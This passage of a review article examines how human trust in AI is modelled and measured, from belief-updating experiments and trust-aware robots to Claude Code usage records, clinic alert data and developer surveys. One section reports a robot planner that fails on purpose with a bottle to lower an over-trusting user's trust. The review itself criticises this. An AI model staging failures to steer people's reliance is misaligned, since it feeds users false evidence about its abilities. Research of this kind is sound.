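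Forgetting is useful when the AI can change. Suppose a user has seen 900 correct outputs out of 1,000, and then an update makes the AI fail ten times in a row. If she weighted every output equally, her estimate of its accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

*When Algorithms Err* found that early errors sometimes do lasting harm, which neither addition explains. One possible explanation is that people discount evidence against their current opinion. Someone who sees the AI fail at the start would then give too little weight to its later successes.

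These rules all treat the AI's quality as independent of what users do. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) analysed a theoretical game in which developers respond to how closely users check their products. AI remained both safe and widely used only when penalties for unsafe AI exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still check occasionally.

### Do people follow the formula?

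Biswas and colleagues had 240 adults in the United States work with a scripted AI on three tasks in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time when it checked grammar, 60% when it planned a day trip and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

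The researchers compared each change in these estimates with the change the formula predicted. The slope was about 0.5, so when the formula predicted a rise of 4 points, the average estimate rose by about 2. They concluded that people learn in the right direction but too cautiously.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), published in August, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates had not changed after feedback. The slope was 0.494 across all the trials that could be compared with the formula, but 0.949 across those where the estimate changed.

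The second slope includes only trials on which the estimate changed, so it is not a learning rate and does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Suppose the formula calls for a rise of 4 points after each of four correct answers. One user learns at half that rate and moves the slider only when it is at least 4 points away from what they currently believe. Another user ignores every other answer but responds fully to the rest. Both users move the slider 4 points on two of the four trials, so the second slope is the same for both.

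| Correct answer | Formula | Slow learner's private belief | Inattentive learner's private belief | Estimate either one reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | +4 | +2 | +4 | +4 |
| Third | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | +4 | +2 | +4 | +4 |

Both users report 8 points of change where the formula gives 16, a ratio of 0.5. On the two trials where their estimates changed, the ratio is 1, even though the slow learner never learned at more than half the predicted rate. Biswas and colleagues therefore present the 0.949 as a description of the reports. Paying people for precise estimates might distinguish the two cases, because the slow learner would then have a reason to report every 2-point change.

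Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials, although the outcomes they saw contradicted their beliefs roughly as much as they did for everyone else. Their estimates were, on average, 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. For the other participants, this distance shrank from 30.5 points to 21.1.

The slope of 0.494 also depends on S. People may overestimate how much one answer would affect them. If so, the estimate of S would be too small, the formula would predict changes that were too large, and people would look more cautious than they are. Many participants struggled with the hypothetical questions. Their answers gave a usable S in only 440 of the 720 cases, where each case is one person doing one task. For another 216, the researchers assumed that S was 10.

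### Inferring trust from takeovers

People supervising a drone cannot rate their trust every few seconds, so hidden-state models treat trust as unobserved and estimate it from other events. Such a model needs a state (trust), an update rule for how trust changes, and an observation rule for how it affects what people do.

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, one of the best-known models, in 2015. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes how it works. The data came from 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as its vision software followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries in satellite images. They could take over the steering at any time. The interface also encouraged them to press a button every five to ten seconds to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and they rated their trust after each one-minute session.

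The state is a trust value between 0 and 1. OPTIMo doesn't settle on one value but gives a probability to every possible value, and it revises these probabilities every three seconds or so. The update rule is:

new trust = old trust + bias + A × performance + B × change in performance + noise

Performance is 1 when the software is working and 0 when it fails. The other numbers are fitted separately for each person. For one participant, the bias was −0.0089, A was 0.0153 and B was 0.0029. This person's trust was therefore expected to rise by 0.0064 in each interval when the software kept working, fall by 0.0118 when it first failed, and fall by 0.0089 in each further interval of failure.

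The observation rule for takeovers is:

chance of takeover = s(C + D × trust + E × change in trust + F × outside cause)

The function s turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For the same participant, C was 131.2 and D was −157.1. Suppose trust has been steady and OPTIMo considers three values equally likely when the participant takes over. It multiplies each value's probability by the chance of a takeover at that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

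| Possible trust | Probability before | Chance of takeover | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33.3% | 99.6% | 75.7% |
| 0.84 | 33.3% | 31.8% | 24.2% |
| 0.88 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average estimate falls from 0.84 to 0.81. If the drone had just reached a point where it had to follow a different boundary, the participant would have needed to steer anyway. OPTIMo treats this as an outside cause, with F at 83.84. A takeover is then almost certain at all three values, so it provides no information about trust.

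Xu trained this participant's model on five sessions and tested it on the next five. Its typical error in predicting the trust ratings was 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. It was right about takeovers in 72% of intervals and about the three trust buttons 70% of the time. These figures come from one person and only five test ratings. The model predicted the ratings from the trust buttons as well as from behaviour. The 72% is hard to judge without knowing how often the participant took over, because a model that never predicted a takeover would do equally well for someone who took over in 28% of intervals.

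OPTIMo accounts for an outside cause only if someone has added it to the model. It has no term for self-confidence, for example. In the experiment with three tasks, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, while 10-point higher self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If a drone supervisor took over more often because she had become better at steering, OPTIMo's estimate of her trust would therefore fall.

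Other hidden-state models use different evidence, such as the brain activity in Qin and colleagues' study. Guo and Yang's model uses the AI's record of successes and failures, along with occasional trust ratings.

### Choosing actions by estimated trust

A robot with an estimate of someone's trust can use it to decide what to do next. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with a robot arm that cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object. The team scored points as follows:

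| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The points let researchers separate trust from risk. Letting the robot continue is worthwhile for the glass only if its chance of success is above 75%, and for the can only if it is above 67%. For a bottle, any chance is enough. Someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance with every object should therefore stop it only at the glass. An observer who ignored the stakes might mistake this for a sudden loss of trust.

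The model was fitted to data from 222 online participants who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. It treats trust as a hidden value from 1 to 7 that tends to rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails. Trust affects the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with each object. When the robot uses the model, it doesn't see ratings, so it estimates trust from events. It then plans the sequence of actions with the highest expected score, accounting for how each action will change the person's trust.

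This robot started with the bottles and left the glass until it estimated that trust was high enough. A comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass. Neither robot failed. With the first robot, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often among 201 new online participants and 71% less often among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm. Teams with the first robot also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

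The results show that building trust on easy objects helps, but not that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A robot with a fixed rule to move the cheapest objects first might have done just as well. The evidence that including trust improved the model's predictions is also weak. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for one without it (higher is better), but it also had at least three more adjustable parameters. Under the Akaike criterion, a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should improve the log-likelihood by at least 1. The gain was 3.03, just above the minimum of 3 for three extra parameters.

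Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that was likely to break the glass. Its best plan was sometimes to fail with a bottle on purpose, so that an overly trusting person would step in before it reached the glass. The goal was to maximise the team's score rather than trust, and dropping a sealed bottle carried no penalty. Their robot arm could not talk, but a system that can give explanations should warn the user about the glass instead, because a staged failure gives the user false evidence that the robot is bad at picking up bottles.

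### Trust that carries over to another task

Most of these models track one trust value, but a radiologist may trust an AI to find fractures and not to find nodules. Soh and colleagues instead treat trust as a hidden function that can predict a person's trust in a robot across different tasks, according to a summary in *TIP* (2023), a paper on teams of several people and robots. In such a model, context is part of trust itself, because the model gives a separate value for each task and what happens in one task can affect the others. A simple rule of this kind would be:

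change in trust for task B = similarity of A and B × change in trust for task A

If the similarity between two tasks is 1, experience with one changes trust in both by the same amount. If it is 0, that experience has no effect on trust in the other.

In the experiment with three tasks, people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task, but that standard seems too strict. The same AI did all three tasks, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each one, so someone who had seen it fail at grammar had some reason to doubt its travel plans.

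Part of the link could also be habit, since some people give high estimates whatever they have seen. The statistical model allowed for differences between people, but two observations per person were too few to estimate those differences precisely. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence because it depended on the order that the researchers assigned. This accuracy also predicted people's starting estimates on the next task, as long as the analysis left out their earlier estimates. This suggests that experience itself carried over.

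Researchers could test whether people transfer the right amount of trust from one task to another by having them use several AIs. One group would use AIs that were each equally good at every task, and another would use AIs with uneven skills. Sensible users in the second group should learn to transfer less trust when they meet a new AI.

### Telling a good model from a good fit

A flexible enough model can fit almost any set of trust ratings. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025), 53 people looked for soldiers in images with an AI's advice over five sessions. A decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of simple tests to the data, explained about 70% of the variation in their trust ratings.

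Two of the model's most useful inputs were each person's first trust rating and their participant number. A participant number can help only if the same person also appears in the training data, so the 70% doesn't measure how well the model would predict a new user's trust. The same is true of the results of most of the sensor studies. Fer and colleagues also left out the first session because the ratings varied so much, although that may be when people had the most to learn about the AI.

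A model's predictions should also be more accurate than assuming that trust has stayed the same. Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who rated their trust in simulated drones 100 times in about an hour. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for OPTIMo. But they had simplified OPTIMo to use only the drones' performance, leaving out the takeovers it was designed to learn from. They gave their own model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Most people's trust levelled off, so repeating the last known rating might also have worked well, but Guo and Yang did not report that comparison.

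Even when a model fits better than its rivals, people may not be following its rule. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues fitted 13 rules to 656 series of ten estimates. "No change" fitted best in 36% of the series, a rule with different learning rates for good and bad news in 26%, and the simple counting formula in only six series. They then simulated users who followed some of these rules. The same method identified the correct rule for 60% of the simulated users who never changed their estimate, 40% of those with different rates for good and bad news, and only 4% of those who gradually forgot old evidence. Ten trials are therefore too few to reliably identify a real person's rule.

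Longer series would help, but researchers can also choose outcomes for which the models make different predictions. They could give every user the same successes and failures, and randomly assign some to see the failures first and others last. Simple counting predicts that both groups will end with the same belief. Forgetting predicts a lower final belief when the failures come last, while discounting contrary evidence can predict a higher one. Publishing each model's prediction before collecting the data would prevent anyone from adjusting a model afterwards to fit the result.

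Models that infer trust from behaviour need the same test as body sensors, in which researchers vary workload separately from trust. Otherwise, a drone supervisor who is too busy to take over could appear to trust the software more than they do.

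## Usage records and surveys from deployed AI systems

Most experiments on trust last a few hours or days, and researchers decide what the AI gets wrong. Companies that run AI products have records of how people use them at work over many months. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and mistakes have real consequences for the users. But the users choose their own tasks, the software keeps changing, and the records seldom show whether the AI was right.

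### Claude Code users over hundreds of sessions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. In early 2026, it asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision changes with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

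Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. If both this measure and the previous one tracked trust, the previous figure would suggest that trust had risen, while the increase in interruptions would suggest that it had fallen. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

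The reasons for interrupting fit this account fairly well. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are rough, but many interruptions have little to do with distrust.

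However, both rates are averages over all sessions, so they don't show that people monitor the sessions they auto-approve. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If every session has the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%, even if nobody monitors the auto-approved work. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show whether users interrupt the ones they auto-approve.

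### More trust, or different users?

Only a small fraction of users who reach 10 sessions go on to reach 750, so dropout alone could produce the rise in auto-approval. If 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, 80 never do, and 50 of those 80 stop using the system, the share of remaining users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody changed their behaviour.

This kind of selection could be strong in Anthropic's data, which covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, a user had to average about five a day. Such people may have wanted a more independent agent from the start. Anthropic can link sessions from the same user, so it could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and look back at their first 50. If they auto-approved 20% of those early sessions, their behavior changed over time.

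The tasks also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers would charge for the work, rose by 27%. Someone drafting a document may auto-approve the agent's actions because little can go wrong. Harder tasks need more human input, which could explain some of the extra interruptions, as the February study acknowledges.

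A user's later sessions also tend to involve newer models. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may sensibly give an agent more freedom because it has become more trustworthy, and new users might do the same.

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain growing autonomy, because the length of the longest turns rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 instead of jumping with each release. This is weak evidence, since users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The increase also concerns only the longest turn in a thousand, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. A better test would compare the 200th sessions of people who signed up in different months, which should show the same level of autonomy if only experience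 matters.

### Approving out of habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts reflexively. This is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve one request after another stop examining them.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, because it would be correct if 97% of the requests were acceptable. Most requests are probably routine, such as a request to run a test. The contrast with plans doesn't prove it either, because a programmer may reject a safe plan if she wants the work done differently, but she has little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

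An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People who approve a dangerous command may trust the AI so much that they see no need to read its requests. But they may also approve it out of habit because the last 50 requests were harmless, or because they want to finish the task. If habit is the reason, approvals will stay high even when trust falls. A programmer could lower her trust rating from 6 to 3 after a bad week and still click "approve" just as quickly. Approval rates are therefore a particularly poor measure of trust when requests are frequent and nearly always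 harmless.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are at work. The testers were not using their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of those who saw the dangerous command late. To rule this out, researchers could have everyone answer 60 prompts and randomly place the dangerous one fifth or fifty-fifth. They should also count refusals of safe commands, to learn whether people get worse at recognising danger or just more willing to accept everything.

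Anthropic was arguing for its own product. Its article argues for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, and that argument is stronger if people review prompts badly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the article, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection from malicious instructions. The figures on human reviewers also need independent confirmation.

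### When the default changes

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. In this mode, the agent acts without asking unless an automated check blocks the action. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on these plans.

This changes what auto-approval means. Before August, people had to choose it, and now many get it by doing nothing. Suppose 30% of users have chosen automatic approval, 20% have chosen manual approval, and 50% have never opened the settings:

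| Users | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Chose automatic (30%) | Automatic | Automatic |
| Chose manual (20%) | Manual | Manual |
| Never chose (50%) | Manual | Automatic |
| Total on automatic | 30% | 80% |

The total rises by 50 percentage points overnight without any change in trust, so a graph that continued the February series past this date would be misleading. New users would start near the top, and the share could even fall with experience as some of them learned to switch manual approval back on.

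Users with full auto-approval let the agent act without review, whereas users in auto mode may be relying on the automated check. Interruptions change too, because a new user who sees fewer prompts has fewer chances to refuse an action in advance and may have to stop the agent instead.

The old default also affected the February figures. Everyone started with manual approval, so part of the rise from 20% to over 40% may only reflect people finding the setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. Under either default, the most informative users are those who deliberately change it. Records should therefore include the default at the time and whether the user chose the current mode. Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer, so they could serve as a comparison group, although their administrators can choose the mode for them.

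### When an update makes expectations out of date

An update can change an AI's errors without changing anything the user sees on the screen. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients, so what she learned is no longer true.

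Engineers call a software update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an AI update compatible if it is right wherever the old version was right. They measure this with a score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85 right, including 72 of the original 80. The score is 72/80, or 0.9. The new version corrects 13 old errors and introduces 8 new ones.

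The researchers tested the effect of such updates in a game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern that people could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some workers. Teams with the updated AI did better than those without an update if the new version made no new errors, but worse if it did.

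The example with 100 cases shows how this can happen. A user who knows the old version perfectly accepts its 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. If she keeps accepting its advice on those 80 cases after the update, she earns $2.88 from the 72 correct answers and loses $1.28 on the eight new errors, for a total of $1.60. She also still rejects the AI's help on the 13 cases it has learned to handle. She now over-relies on the AI in some cases and under-relies on it in others, though her trust rating may not have changed. If she learned the new version's errors, she could earn $3.40.

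Large losses of compatibility also occur in models trained on real data. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. When one type of model was used to predict deaths in hospital, the second version was better overall but got right only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Developers can reduce these losses by adding a penalty for new errors during training. Up to a point, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly in their tests.

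A coding agent's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so its users may have less precise knowledge of them that an update could make outdated. But updates are frequent. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026), an article from a question-and-answer site for programmers, compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, which the cook must relearn each time.

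To find out whether users have noticed an update, researchers could run the old and new versions on the same past tasks and identify the kinds of task where the results differ. They could then see whether users start checking the system's work on those tasks more carefully. Steady trust after an update may mean only that users haven't come across the new errors yet.

### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

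Usage records from medicine have similar problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an advice tool based on GPT-4o in 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. From January to April 2025, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The tool read clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but could leave their decision unchanged.

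Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part was still red when the tool last checked it. Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and decided not to act, so it doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians considered the advice and rejected it.

For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. This gave the researchers a baseline, because clinicians correct some problems without help. In the first month, the left-in-red rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. Counting how many clinicians had the tool, or how many alerts they acknowledged, would not have shown how little the tool was affecting their decisions.

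Penda then began coaching clinicians, telling each one how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues', and praising those who used the tool well. The rate fell substantially, but from then on it also reflected how much clinicians wanted to please their managers, so the fall can't be read as a rise in trust.

The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. Penda was also adjusting the alert thresholds during the first month, which could explain some of the fall. The silent alerts can be used to distinguish these explanations, because looser thresholds would reduce red alerts in both groups.

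Some clinicians may have learned only how to write notes that avoided alerts. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it. This is good evidence that more than the alerts had changed, although the physicians, like the software, had to judge each visit from the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

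The share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* summarises a later randomised trial of more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Notes and recommendations were better with the tool, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. An increase in how often clinicians follow an AI's advice is therefore not enough to show that patients benefit.

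### The same survey with a different question

Surveys can ask about trust directly, and repeating them every year should show how it changes. Stack Overflow surveys programmers annually. Stack Overflow (2025) asked how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, while Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much they trusted the output and offered a new set of answers:

| 2025 answer | Share | 2026 answer | Share |
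|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% | Many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% | Many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% | When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% | Low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| | | Not for most tasks | 12.3% |

According to the 2026 results page, 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, though the 2025 results add up to about 33%. The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the first four answers. A programmer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could easily have said in 2026 that she trusts it when she can verify the output. The comparison would count her as having gained trust even if her opinion had not changed.

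That answer hardly describes trust in Lee and See's sense, which requires uncertainty and something to lose. A programmer who can easily check the output faces little of either. *Stack Overflow survey finds developers wary of AI tools* (Salivio, 2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same survey, emphasising that only 6.6% would trust AI with an important decision.

Responses to a question whose answer options changed only slightly suggest that attitudes changed much less. About 60% of respondents had a favourable view of using AI tools in 2025, and 62% did in 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also reports that 71% of daily users had a positive view. Daily use may improve people's opinion of AI, or people who like AI may use it more.

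The respondents may also have changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they are volunteers recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's website, blog and email list. The 2026 survey stopped asking whether people were developers by profession. According to Stack Overflow, 64% of respondents were visiting the site less often for simple questions, so programmers who now take all their questions to an AI may never see the survey invitation. About 33,000 people answered the trust question in 2025, and about 14,000 in 2026.

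Surveys and usage records can also seem to disagree because they count different things. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Usage records show auto-approval in over 40% of experienced users' Claude Code sessions. The first figure is a share of people, and the second is a share of sessions. If one programmer runs nine sessions on autopilot and nine others run one supervised session each, half of the sessions are on autopilot but only a tenth of the people use it.

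### Yearly samples and following the same people

A survey that draws a new sample each year can't show how individuals change, even if its questions stay the same. Suppose 100 programmers rate their trust in AI at 3.0 on average in the first year. By the second year, their average has fallen to 2.6, but 100 newcomers with an average of 3.8 have joined the profession. A sample that represents both groups equally gives an average of 3.2, which is higher than in the first year even though the original programmers' trust fell.

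| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Newcomers | – | 3.8 |
| All programmers | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The yearly survey shows that trust among programmers has risen, while a panel study, in which the same people are questioned each time, shows that the original programmers have lost trust. Both findings are correct. An employer deciding how much training to offer this year's staff needs the survey result, and a designer who wants to know how a year of experience affects users needs the panel result.

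Panels lose people over time, and without new members they stop representing the profession. A rotating panel combines the two designs by questioning some of last year's respondents again and adding new ones each year. Stack Overflow publishes individual answers without identifying information, so outside researchers can't follow anyone from one survey to the next. The company could ask for volunteers to be questioned again and give each one a private code that links their answers across surveys.

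AI companies can already follow the same accounts for months, but their records show what users do without measuring their attitudes. The companies could ask a random sample of consenting users a short question about trust a few times a year and link the answers to what those users approve, interrupt and reject.

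## Experiments with explanations that adapt to the user

A company that linked users' trust ratings to what they approve and reject could also use the results to change what the AI tells each user next. For example, the AI might give a radiologist who ignores good warnings more reasons to believe them, and give one who accepts everything reasons for doubt. Several such systems have been tested with users in experiments, unlike the sensor-driven framework for emergency teams, but most of them adapt only to a limited extent.

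### The adaptive loop

A fully adaptive system repeats five steps. Suppose it works with a radiologist in her second month:

1. It observes that she has dismissed three nodule warnings today and rated her trust at 3 out of 10.
2. It estimates her state, in this case that she trusts its nodule warnings less than they deserve.
3. It chooses an explanation. The next warning comes with a sentence on how this shadow differs from a nipple shadow.
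4. It checks the effect by comparing her decision with the confirmed diagnosis.
5. It updates its estimate of her trust and its record of which explanations help her.

*Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization* (Conati, Verbert and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of this kind. It distinguishes the user's traits, such as personality and reading ability, which hardly change over short periods, from states such as attention and interest, which can change within minutes.

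The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because the radiologist might have accepted the next warning whatever explanation she saw. To test this, the system could show its standard explanation on a random tenth of her cases and compare her decisions on those cases with her decisions on the rest.

In the third step, the system can vary the content (reasons for or against the advice), the amount of detail, the order and the timing, which includes whether to explain at all. What it should choose depends on its aim:

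| Aim | What the system must measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Answers to test questions | She learns facts that don't affect her decisions |
| Accurate decisions | The correct answers | They may arrive weeks later |
| Satisfaction | Her ratings of the explanations | She may like explanations that mislead her |
| Calibrated trust | Her trust and the AI's real ability | Her trust can be right on average and wrong on the case in front of her |

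### Giving people the explanations they like

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these aims. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, a simulated assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a picture that highlighted the important parts of the scene, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for those contained a clue to the error, such as a reference to the weather.

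In a first study, 30 people tried all three types of explanation. They liked sentences best, and followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. But people did not do best with the type they preferred.

In the second study, with 60 people, the assistant adapted. Participants said after each junction whether they wanted more explanations of that type. From these answers, the assistant calculated how likely it should be to show each type next. It made a second calculation from the participant's wrong turns, and a "balanced" version of the assistant combined the two:

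chance of a type = w × chance based on preference + (1 − w) × chance based on performance

The weight w is high when a neural network predicts that the participant will turn the right way, and low when it predicts a mistake. Take someone who likes highlighted pictures but makes fewer mistakes with sentences:

| | Sentence | Picture | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on preference | 20% | 70% | 10% |
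| Based on performance | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Combined, mistake unlikely (w = 0.8) | 28% | 58% | 14% |
| Combined, mistake likely (w = 0.2) | 52% | 22% | 26% |

Each participant used the balanced version and one of four alternatives. When the assistant considered only preferences, people gave more positive feedback at the junctions, but they followed more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the balanced version. They also followed more wrong advice when the assistant picked explanations at random. The balanced version did not differ significantly from one that considered only performance, or from one that gave everybody explanations in sentences.

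This is fairly good evidence against aiming only at what people like. The case for balancing is weaker, since a designer who had run the first study could have given everyone sentences and skipped the adaptation. Silva and colleagues reply that designers rarely know the best type in advance, and that the balanced version does no worse than the best type. But four comparisons shared 60 people, too few to show that two versions are equally good. Calculating w also required knowing the right turn, which the assistant could simply have recommended.

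In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI in general. An answer that users prefer now can make them over-rely on the AI later, while admitting uncertainty may be less popular but lead to better work. They want developers to optimise what the person and the AI achieve together over a series of interactions.

A system can also change how much trust a task requires instead of trying to change the user's trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) suggests this for search and rescue robots, in a framework that is still an outline. If trust is too low for a robot to act alone, a human teammate can take more control.

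### Supporting explanations and counter-explanations

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted explanations to how much people said they trusted the AI. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients, choosing from four conditions.

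The AI was simulated, and its standard version was right 71% of the time. Some of the laypeople used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Without help, the doctors were right 74% of the time and the laypeople 67%.

A preliminary study measured how the doctors' mistakes varied with the trust they had reported after the previous case. It counted only cases where the doctor and the AI first disagreed:

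| Doctor's mistake | At the extreme level of trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 26% (high trust) | 8% |
| Rejected a correct diagnosis | 68% (low trust) | 40% |

Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as a bias that impairs people's judgement. The figures also fit a simpler account, in which trust lowers doctors' threshold for accepting advice without making them worse at judging it.

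Trust correlated with the switch rate at 0.80 to 0.95, but these correlations use the average switch rate at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust would predict a single decision much less well. The averages also mix doctors who always trust the AI with doctors whose trust has just risen.

For the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote a short supporting explanation for every possible answer and a short counter-explanation giving one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. When the AI diagnosed acute laryngitis, for example, the counter-explanation was that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. People in the adaptive groups saw a supporting explanation when their trust was below 5, or a counter-explanation when it was above 8. Other groups saw an explanation every time or never. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

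The table compares the adaptive groups with people who never saw explanations. The ranges cover doctors and laypeople with both versions of the AI.

| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

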